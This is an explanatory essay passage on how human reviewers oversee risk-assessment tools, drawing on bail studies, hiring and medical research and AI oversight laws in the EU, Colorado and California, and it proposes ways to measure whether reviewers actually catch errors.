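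Kentucky has corrected the programme by changing the rule for everyone. In April 2020, its Supreme Court temporarily expanded the programme to get people out of crowded jails faster during the pandemic (Dudgeon, Blair and Darcy, *Kentucky Court of Justice Response to COVID 19*). The expansion covered all non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and the lowest class of felony, according to Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*. Until then, release without a judge had been mandatory for most misdemeanours but optional for many low-level felonies (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy). In August 2021, the court narrowed the emergency rules to exclude defendants at high risk of missing court, the state's chief justice, Minton (2021), wrote in *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*.

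Each of these changes has a date, a text and a court that can be asked to defend it. The retreat from the 2011 recommendation had none of these, because judges made it over thousands of separate phone calls, giving a brief reason or none that anyone remembered. A researcher needed a million case records to establish that it had happened.

Some reformers have concluded that judges should have less choice. When Illinois ended money bail in 2023, its advocates wanted "bright-line rules" because earlier reforms had relied on judges to use their powers sparingly. But judges there can still order detention outright. Albright cites a 2025 study by Sims that found daily jail populations fell by 16–18%, less than expected. When a rule removes one option, reviewers can still use the others to return to their old habits.

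A default also lasts only as long as whoever controls it supports it. The Supreme Court could end Kentucky's administrative release with a single order, even though thousands of judges' decisions could not gradually weaken it. In June 2017, the American immigration agency did something similar when it stopped its program from recommending release.

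## Whether following more often leads to better decisions

Kentucky's administrative release took judges out of about a fifth of cases. How much the state lost depends on how good those judges' overrides would have been. Similarly, getting reviewers to follow a tool more often is worthwhile only if their overrides do harm.

Suppose a tool chooses between two actions and all mistakes are equally bad. Reviewers then improve on the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right, which is hard when the tool seldom errs. Let b be the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer overrides, and a the share of right ones. If the tool is wrong in 15% of cases, the reviewer improves on it when

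0.15 × b > 0.85 × a, which means when b > 5.7 × a

If a tool is right in 85% of cases, and a reviewer overrides 30% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, the final decisions would be right in only 81% of cases, even though the reviewer has some ability to spot errors.

Judges may have a better chance than this suggests, because risk tools predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This is the probability that a tool assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The tools' scores leave plenty of room for a judge to improve on their predictions by using relevant information the tools lack.

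### Bail judges compared with their tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges use that room. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points from criminal history and other facts to give scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new criminal activity, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these people and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

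Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 86 whom the tool recommended detaining and detained about 101 whom it recommended releasing. These overrides mainly changed which defendants were released, since judges released 83% overall and would have released 84% if they had always followed the tool.

The researchers compared the misconduct rate of people each judge released with that of people the tool would have released at the same release rate, because a strict judge should have a lower rate simply from releasing fewer people. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how often the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. A judge who ranked defendants as the tool did would have the same misconduct rate as the tool, even if the judge preferred a different cut-off, so any difference must come from ranking people differently.

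Judges had jailed some of the people the tool would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. To do this, they used the court's nearly random assignment of judges to cases. For a given cut-off, they plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the share of defendants below the cut-off whom that judge released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone.

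In the 2023 working paper, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool, with a standard error of 0.5. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The version published in 2025 reports the same 90% and 10% split and states that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

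The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. Since judges detained 17% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean judges jailed safer people than they let go. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the rate among the detained could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21%. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points.

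Without extending the line or using the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious analysis extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that. The share is still at least 87%, so the main result does not depend on extending the line all the way.

The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might also have cared more about violent crime than missed court dates. The researchers found similar results for each type of misconduct, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

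Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor performance. Judges had first set a money condition for 37% of the people released, so some of the 2.4 points could reflect who could pay rather than how well judges ranked defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for people with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges would do well. Having been a police officer was the only characteristic that made a statistically significant difference, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

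The groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the tool left out. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for reasons such as posing a threat to others, even though these flags did predict misconduct.

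Other defendants' cases also influenced the weaker judges. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, although the case was almost irrelevant to the defendants who followed. The better judges' release rate hardly changed, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points and a standard error of 2.2, so a small reaction is still possible.

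When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than the tool among people with the same potential for misconduct, so their accuracy did not make their decisions less fair by this measure.

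Better judges also set different conditions of release. They set money bail about 10 percentage points less often than weaker judges for people with the same scores, ordered supervision 13 points more often, and imposed drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, these judges may have done well partly because they managed risks better after release. In that case, the comparison with the tool would overstate the accuracy of their predictions.

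The label "better" is also generous, because the researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the tool. Some judges in that group may therefore have been slightly worse than the tool.

### The Wisconsin trial

The Dane County trial instead tested whether judges decide better with a tool than without one. The printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 points in the 1,891 cases, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve judges' decisions about cash bail.

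Without the printout, 22.4% of people received a signature bond and then had new criminal activity on record, compared with 21.3% with it. Needless cash bail also fell by about 0.7 points, so the two kinds of mistake together fell by 1.7 points. But the standard error is almost 4 points, so the figures are compatible with a useful improvement of 9 points fewer mistakes, or with 5 points more.

A tool that changes few decisions has little chance to help. If it changed 5.6% of decisions, equal to the net increase in agreement, and 60% of those changes corrected mistakes while 40% introduced them, the error rate would fall by 0.056 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.1 percentage points. A trial of this size would probably not detect a reduction that small.

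The researchers also calculated how the tool would have done by itself. It recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while judges imposed it on 25%. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and violent crime. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. In a rare test of a newer AI system on real bail cases, replacing judges with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

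Researchers can show that the tool does worse even though many outcomes are missing. Among the cases without a printout, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so their later behaviour is on record. In another 89 cases, judges imposed cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond, and what those people would have done on a signature bond is unknown.

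If, for illustration, 5% of the 195 were later arrested for a violent crime, the tool would have been right about 10 of them and wrong about 185. Even if it was right about all 89 of the others, it would have made more mistakes than the judges. But when an outcome is this rare, never asking for cash bail would produce the fewest mistakes. The comparison therefore penalizes the tool heavily for being strict, and is a weaker measure of how well it ranks people by risk.

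Imai and colleagues, who analysed an earlier version of the data, concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county considers misconduct serious enough, and suggested that the same might be true of judges' own decisions. They also found hints that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

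Dane County adopted the tool for general use before anyone had analysed the full trial. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 3, 2020 the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody instead of half.

### Why both studies can be right

The judges did worse than the tool in the study that compared rankings at the same release rate, but better in the study that compared final decisions at the tool's actual cut-off. These results are compatible because a tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too strict.

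Take 100 invented defendants, of whom 20 would offend on a signature bond:

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Offenders given a signature bond | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |

The tool makes more mistakes than the judge when it uses its existing cut-off, as in Wisconsin. If the cut-off is set so that the tool recommends as many signature bonds as the judge grants, it makes fewer mistakes than the judge, as in the mid-Atlantic city. A county with such a tool could improve decisions by changing the cut-off, but pressing judges to follow the existing recommendations would lead to more unnecessary cash bail.

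Whether the tool does better than the judge also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless cash bail counts w times as much as a missed offender, the judge's mistakes add up to 14 + 19w and the tool's, at its own cut-off, to 10 + 26w. The tool does better when w is below 4/7 (about 0.57). People who agree on the facts could therefore still disagree about whether judges should follow the tool, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

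The judges in the two places also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. Dane County judges had a sworn police account and heard from both lawyers, so their overrides may have rested on better information. No one has tested whether this made a difference by comparing the Dane County judges with their tool at the same release rate.

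### Judges who followed release advice in Pennsylvania

RAND compared judges in Pennsylvania who followed a pretrial tool to very different degrees. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges with high compliance released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low compliance, but the defendants assigned to each group had the same recidivism rate.

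That is encouraging, because the rates cover everyone assigned to a judge, including people in jail who had less opportunity to offend. The additional people released may have posed little risk, or jail may have prevented some crimes at first but made people more likely to offend later, for instance because they had lost their jobs.

This comparison would be misleading if the two groups of judges saw different defendants. A judge's area helps to predict compliance, so judges who followed the tool may have worked in places where people were less likely to reoffend anyway, and their additional releases could have raised recidivism to the level found elsewhere. Nearly random assignment in the mid-Atlantic city avoids much of this problem, and judges there who released more people did not see higher misconduct rates among them.

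RAND also projects that if judges with low compliance followed the tool more often, there would be more releases and smaller racial disparities, with no effect on public safety. This projection assumes that the additional people released would behave like those whom other judges already release. In Kentucky, where judges did become more lenient after 2011, Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose.

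RAND's results concern advice to release people, so they do not show that following advice to detain is harmless or useful. Evidence on detention advice is limited. Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct when judges followed more detention recommendations before an election. In Virginia, full compliance would have sent more young people to jail or prison based on a weak prediction.

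### Hiring managers, doctors and college advisers

Overrides outside the courts have a similarly mixed record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* describes a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. When a manager has a fixed number of vacancies, overriding changes who is hired but not how many, so cut-offs matter less here than in bail. However, a manager with weak applicants might both override more and hire worse people, so comparing managers is less convincing unless their applicants are similar.

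How often reviewers override recommendations does not predict the quality of their overrides in every setting. The better bail judges overrode about as often as the weaker ones, so a court could not have identified the better judges by looking for low override rates.

Doctors also depart from written guidelines. The same paper cites research by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. If so, some departures reflect expertise that is not in the guidelines.

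In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at risk. The advisers had to decide whether to believe a warning and what to do about it. In a randomized trial with 1,037 students, half received intensive advising that combined these warnings with regular meetings. After four years their grade average was 0.16 points higher than the other students', and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher.

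The gains came from the whole programme, so they do not show how much the advisers' judgment contributed. Schechtman and colleagues looked for its effect in records of 5,269 meetings in which advisers chose from 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. They checked whether these choices were related to students' later results even among students with similar administrative records. If they were, the advisers probably knew something relevant that an algorithm using those records would miss.

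Five kinds of action passed this test, and they made up about two-thirds of the actions advisers took. In their notes, advisers mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances that an algorithm would have missed. However, testing 20 kinds of action at the usual 5% level would produce about one such result by chance.

Passing the test also does not prove that the advice helped. An adviser might suggest career counselling mainly to motivated students, who would have done well without it. Schechtman and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, and that data of this kind cannot prove expertise without an experiment. They also lacked the risk predictions that advisers saw at the time, so they could not examine cases where an adviser disagreed with the software.

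Eleven institutions took part in the programme's wider trial, but only Georgia State had significant gains. A university that bought the same kind of software without similarly skilled advisers might get little from it.

### The case for selective compliance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments across many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This implies that people must, on average, be rejecting too much good advice when the AI is better and accepting too much bad advice when they are better themselves.

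Selective compliance means following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and the child-welfare screeners who resisted miscalculated scores may have come close to it. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

In the mid-Atlantic city it is possible to estimate roughly how much selective compliance would be worth. Compared with the tool at the same release rate, the better group of judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points and the weaker group raised it by 3.5. For these to average out at an increase of 2.4 points, the better group must have heard about 22% of cases. This gives three possibilities:

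| Who may depart from the tool's ranking | Misconduct compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|
| All judges, as now | 2.4 points higher |
| Nobody | The same |
| Only the better group | About 0.3 points lower |

Most of the gain would come from preventing the weaker judges' overrides. Keeping the better judges' overrides would add about an eighth to that gain. This extra benefit is small on average, but it could matter more in a court with more skilled judges or with facts that the tool handles badly. It might also be close to zero, because the 1.5-point figure has a standard error of 0.7.

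A court that wanted to let only its better judges override the tool would first have to know who they are. Differences in skill between judges seem to be real, since a judge who did 1 point worse than the tool in the first half of the period did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But even with more than three years of data, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify reliably who is better than the tool, so the court would misclassify some judges.

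The judges themselves have even less evidence about whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that people who find out the correct answer after each case can learn how accurate they and the AI are. Bail judges rarely get this feedback. In the mid-Atlantic city, when a released defendant is arrested for a violent crime, the judge who hears about it is usually not the one who released that person. The judge who made the decision may never learn of the arrest, and the judge who does may become stricter with unrelated defendants.

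## How human oversight can be designed on this evidence

Reviewers can protect people from an AI system's mistakes only if they notice the mistakes, and many reviewers never find out whether their overrides were right. Laws on human oversight mostly require that someone be able to reject the system's output. They contain much less about whether that person is likely to do so well.

### What the law requires

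Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and the courts. Companies that build these systems must enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output "in any particular situation". The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

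Knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. Skitka warned her students that their flight aid was fallible, and nearly all of them still made a mistake by following it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a law article, argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn a hospital about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans a doctor reads in an hour and what happens to a doctor who overrides the system.

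Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. If each checker independently caught 60% of wrong matches, 16% would get past both. But both would be looking at the same match, and each might rely on the other to check it carefully, so more than 16% would probably get through.

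The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cooley dates the change to July 27, 2026.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The leading case from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

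The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding, which Verfassungsblog (2023) notes was a factual one, that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. How often people follow a particular kind of recommendation, such as a low score, can therefore help determine whether the law treats a decision as human or automated.

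The court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

A high refusal rate does not prove that banks relied on the score. But after this ruling, an organization cannot assume that having a person sign off on a decision exempts it from the rule. How the rule applies is less clear when one organization both runs the tool and employs the reviewer, because the court's reasoning depended partly on the agency and the lender being separate.

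American states are writing similar rules, and some of the most detailed have not yet taken effect. Colorado's governor signed a law in May 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and health care. People can ask for "meaningful human review" of a decision against them if an automated tool materially influenced it, and the organization must provide that review as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

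That last condition concerns what reviewers do, so it addresses the problem more directly than Article 14. But the statute gives no test for it, and a reviewer who agrees with the tool in 95% of cases may or may not be defaulting to its output. The attorney general must adopt rules by the same January date, and these could supply a test. Review also happens only when somebody asks for it, so mistakes in the applicant's favour will rarely reach a reviewer.

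California's privacy rules place duties on businesses that use technology to replace human decisions. According to the National Law Review, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business with enough human involvement avoids these duties, according to another National Law Review article.

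California's legislature has also passed a bill that would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. If enacted, it would apply from July 2027, Allwork.Space reports. The bill's review duty is unusually strict. According to a California Legislature analysis, if an employer relied mainly on the system's output, a reviewer would have to investigate independently, and the employer could not use output that the investigation failed to corroborate.

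### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

California's exemption illustrates a general criticism of such rules that Green made in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green, who also worked with Chen on the simulated bail and loan decisions, examined 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasize the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, including a 2020 Washington State law on government use of facial recognition. An organization can get around the restrictions in the first group by adding someone who approves everything. Rules about discretion and meaningful input assume that people can recognize bad advice, but Green argues that most research shows they cannot do so reliably.

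Green's larger objection is that a reviewer who cannot catch errors makes a flawed tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk tool called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

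Oversight can also shift blame to the people with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the police leaders who adopted the system and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the officers who used it.

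One argument against removing reviewers is that they may have information the tool lacks. The Dane County judges, who heard from both lawyers, made fewer mistakes of some kinds than their tool would have made alone. But most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, so extra information is not enough. Green's evidence that judges' overrides are harmful is also weaker than it looks. He counts detaining people against the tool's advice as harmful partly because it raises detention rates, which assumes that the advice was right.

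Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people and let trustworthy tools handle most of those that need little. Before adopting a tool that people will oversee, an agency would have to show that people can oversee it, through experiments first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case.

Testing oversight in advance would be better than assuming it works. But short experiments cannot show whether reviewers will still check the AI's recommendations after two years, so Green would also require monitoring. Public approval also carries a risk, as in Pennsylvania, where opposition led the sentencing commission to remove most of its tool's content and judges ignored what remained.

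### Changing the default or restricting overrides

Of the several options for improving oversight, only changing the default has been tested directly in the field. The evidence for the others comes from experiments, interviews or comparisons between reviewers.

| Design choice | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make the recommended action the default | Kentucky's administrative release | Tested in the field |
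| Restrict overrides | Comparison of better and weaker bail judges | Inference |
| Require reasons for a random sample of decisions | Laboratory work on accountability | Inference |
| Return outcomes to reviewers | Laboratory work on feedback | Inference |
| Limit caseload | Pathology experiment, interviews with judges | Inference |
| Check decisions continuously | Judges after elections, umpires after corrections | Inference |

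Green also lists asking reviewers for a preliminary decision among the promising ideas, though this did not help in the heart-sound trial.

A default determines what happens when nobody acts. Kentucky's administrative release has lasted, but it covered only minor charges, and a default to detain would jail people when nobody acts. One sensible limit would be to make the recommended action automatic only when it is easier to reverse than the alternative. Release is easier to reverse than detention, because a court can order the arrest of someone it released by mistake but cannot give back time spent in jail.

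If a default removes the reviewer, EU law may restrict the resulting decision as solely automated. A national law can authorize such decisions, but the CJEU held that the law must at least let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Green criticizes this safeguard because people have to seek help after the harm is done, and many lack the knowledge or means to ask.

A court could instead keep the reviewer and allow overrides of the tool only for listed reasons. In the mid-Atlantic city, weaker judges gave weight to facts that predicted misconduct poorly, such as a missing telephone number, and a list could exclude these. For example, if 40 of 100 overrides were right and 60 were wrong, they would cause 20 more mistakes than they prevented. If a list allowed only 32 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, the overrides would prevent 8 more mistakes than they caused.

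Reviewers may learn to fit their hunches to the list of approved reasons. In Kentucky, "flight risk" was enough to justify an override. If half of the blocked overrides came back under an approved reason, there would be 36 right overrides and 42 wrong ones, and overriding would again do more harm than good. A list also cannot include facts that nobody foresaw, which are often why an organization wants a reviewer.

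Letting only reviewers with a good record override the AI would address skill more directly. But more than three years of data were not enough to reliably identify the better bail judges, and such a record would leave out mistaken detentions.

Restrictions on overriding may conflict with the law as well. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard a system's output in any situation, and Colorado's reviewers must have authority to override. An organization could send doubtful overrides to a second reviewer with that authority, but the second reviewer's preferences would then matter more, as supervisors' did at ICE.

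### Sampled reasons and feedback

When only overrides need a reason, agreeing is easier than overriding. Requiring reasons for a random sample of all decisions would reduce that difference without adding much work. A judge who hears 200 bail cases a year and overrides the tool in 23% of them would write 46 explanations under an override-only rule. With a 10% sample, the judge would write 20, about 15 of them for decisions that agreed with the tool.

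The laboratory research on accountability suggests that reviewers should know before they decide that they may have to explain their decision, and should not know what the person reading the explanation wants to hear. The manager who bought the tool is therefore a poor choice of reader. The review form could also ask, for example, for the strongest fact against the decision, which is harder to write than "I agree". But reviewers would probably stop making an effort if they found out that nobody read their answers.

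A good explanation does not show that a decision was right, but telling reviewers how their cases turned out could teach them where a tool goes wrong, as feedback does in experiments. Telling judges only about rearrests would probably make them stricter. A better report would also count successes, such as defendants the judge released against the tool's advice who returned to court and were not rearrested. It could also show how similar defendants behaved when other judges released them.

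Reports on individual judges would be imprecise. If a judge hears 200 cases a year, the tool might recommend detention in 40, and at the rates in the 2017 election study the judge would release 27 of those defendants. If 20% of the 27 got into trouble, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so a judge could easily draw the wrong conclusion from one bad year. Combining several years or several judges would make the figures more precise, but each judge would learn less about their own recent decisions.

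### Caseload and continuous checks

A lighter caseload gives reviewers time to look for evidence against a recommendation. The pathology experts and at least one of Esthappan's judges relied more on their tools when rushed. AI systems can add to the time pressure by producing more work to review. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. It also describes an eight-month study at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity from AI came with fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

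Extra time does little to help reviewers who have nothing to check the advice against. Participants in the heart-sound trial could take their time and still accepted much of the wrong advice. A limit on caseload also leaves some cases unreviewed unless the organization hires more people.

Before an organization can choose a caseload, it has to measure what share of errors reviewers catch at different speeds. If a system produces 200 outputs a day, 10 of them wrong, one reviewer working eight hours can check 48 outputs, chosen at random, at ten minutes each. If these careful checks catch 80% of the errors in those 48, the reviewer will find about two of the ten. At just under two and a half minutes each, the reviewer can check all 200, and will find more errors if the quick checks catch more than about 19% of them.

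Continuous checking means examining a few decisions every week instead of holding an occasional audit. Temporary pressure seems to have short-lived effects, as it did on bail judges before an election and perhaps on umpires after a correction. Constant checks might not have a lasting effect either, because reviewers could get used to them. If the checks exposed one kind of mistake more than another, reviewers might also make more of the less visible kind, as the tennis officials apparently did.

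Continuous checks could also catch a slow growth in reliance. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research comparing forms of AI assistance. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and when the guidance later became wrong, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure. Colorado's law requires developers to tell organizations about major updates to a tool, and each notice could prompt a new test.

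### How to tell whether reviewers are checking

The simplest measure is how often reviewers follow each kind of recommendation, tracked over time. To learn whether the advice changes their decisions, an organization could also hide it in a small random share of cases, as Dane County did in half of its cases. Suppose that reviewers who see advice to reject an applicant follow it 90% of the time. The advice has little effect if they also reject 85% of such applicants when it is hidden, but a large effect if they reject only 50%.

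Hiding the advice also gives reviewers practice at deciding alone. The Straits Times notes that pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Green suggests tracking overrides by race, which could show whether reviewers treat people of different races differently when the recommendation is the same.

Review time can show that someone did not read a case, but not that they did. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word file takes about five minutes, so nobody can read it in 20 seconds. A reviewer who took six minutes may have read it or may have just left the window open. Experienced reviewers can also be quick because a case is easy, so this measure is better for detecting a sudden drop in review times across many cases than for judging one person.

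A *planted error* is a test case with a recommendation that the organization knows is wrong. It measures directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer overrides 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 11 points, so the true catch rate is probably between 69% and 91%.

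Fifty cases are too few to detect a moderate decline. If the same reviewer caught 33 of 50 a year later, the 14-point fall from 80% to 66% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. Using 200 planted errors would halve the margin on a single catch rate, but it would double the yearly workload of a judge who hears 200 cases. A court could instead give four planted errors to each of 50 judges, which would measure the whole court's catch rate to within roughly 6 points but provide almost no information about any one judge.

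A reviewer who overrides everything will catch every planted error, so the organization must also count how often reviewers reject good advice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 15% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the good recommendations, 11.5% of final decisions will be wrong, which is better than the tool alone. If the reviewer rejects 15% of them, almost 16% will be wrong, which is slightly worse than the tool alone.

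Planted errors must resemble the tool's real mistakes, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them as tests. Planting many errors could also make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the measured catch rate. A court could not ethically give a judge false advice about a real defendant, so it would have to use closed cases or invented files. Researchers have planted errors in experiments such as the heart-sound trial, but the proposal to monitor judges this way is an inference from that work.

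### Why a compliance target would backfire

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect reviewer follows 90% of its recommendations. A manager who required 95% compliance would force that reviewer to accept half of the tool's errors.

Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better. Green reports that European and British data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often. An organization might respond by telling reviewers to override 10% of recommendations. If the algorithm were wrong in only 2% of cases, at least eight of every ten overrides would be mistakes.

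The right compliance rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. The organization may not know this error rate, and it can change with each update. Reviewers can also meet any compliance target without reading a case, by approving most recommendations and overriding a few at random.

The tool's designers can also help meet the target by moving its recommendations towards what reviewers already want, as ICE's designers had reason to do. Reviewers would find it harder to meet targets for catching planted errors and accepting good advice without checking the cases, though those who learned to spot the cases with planted errors could save their effort for them.
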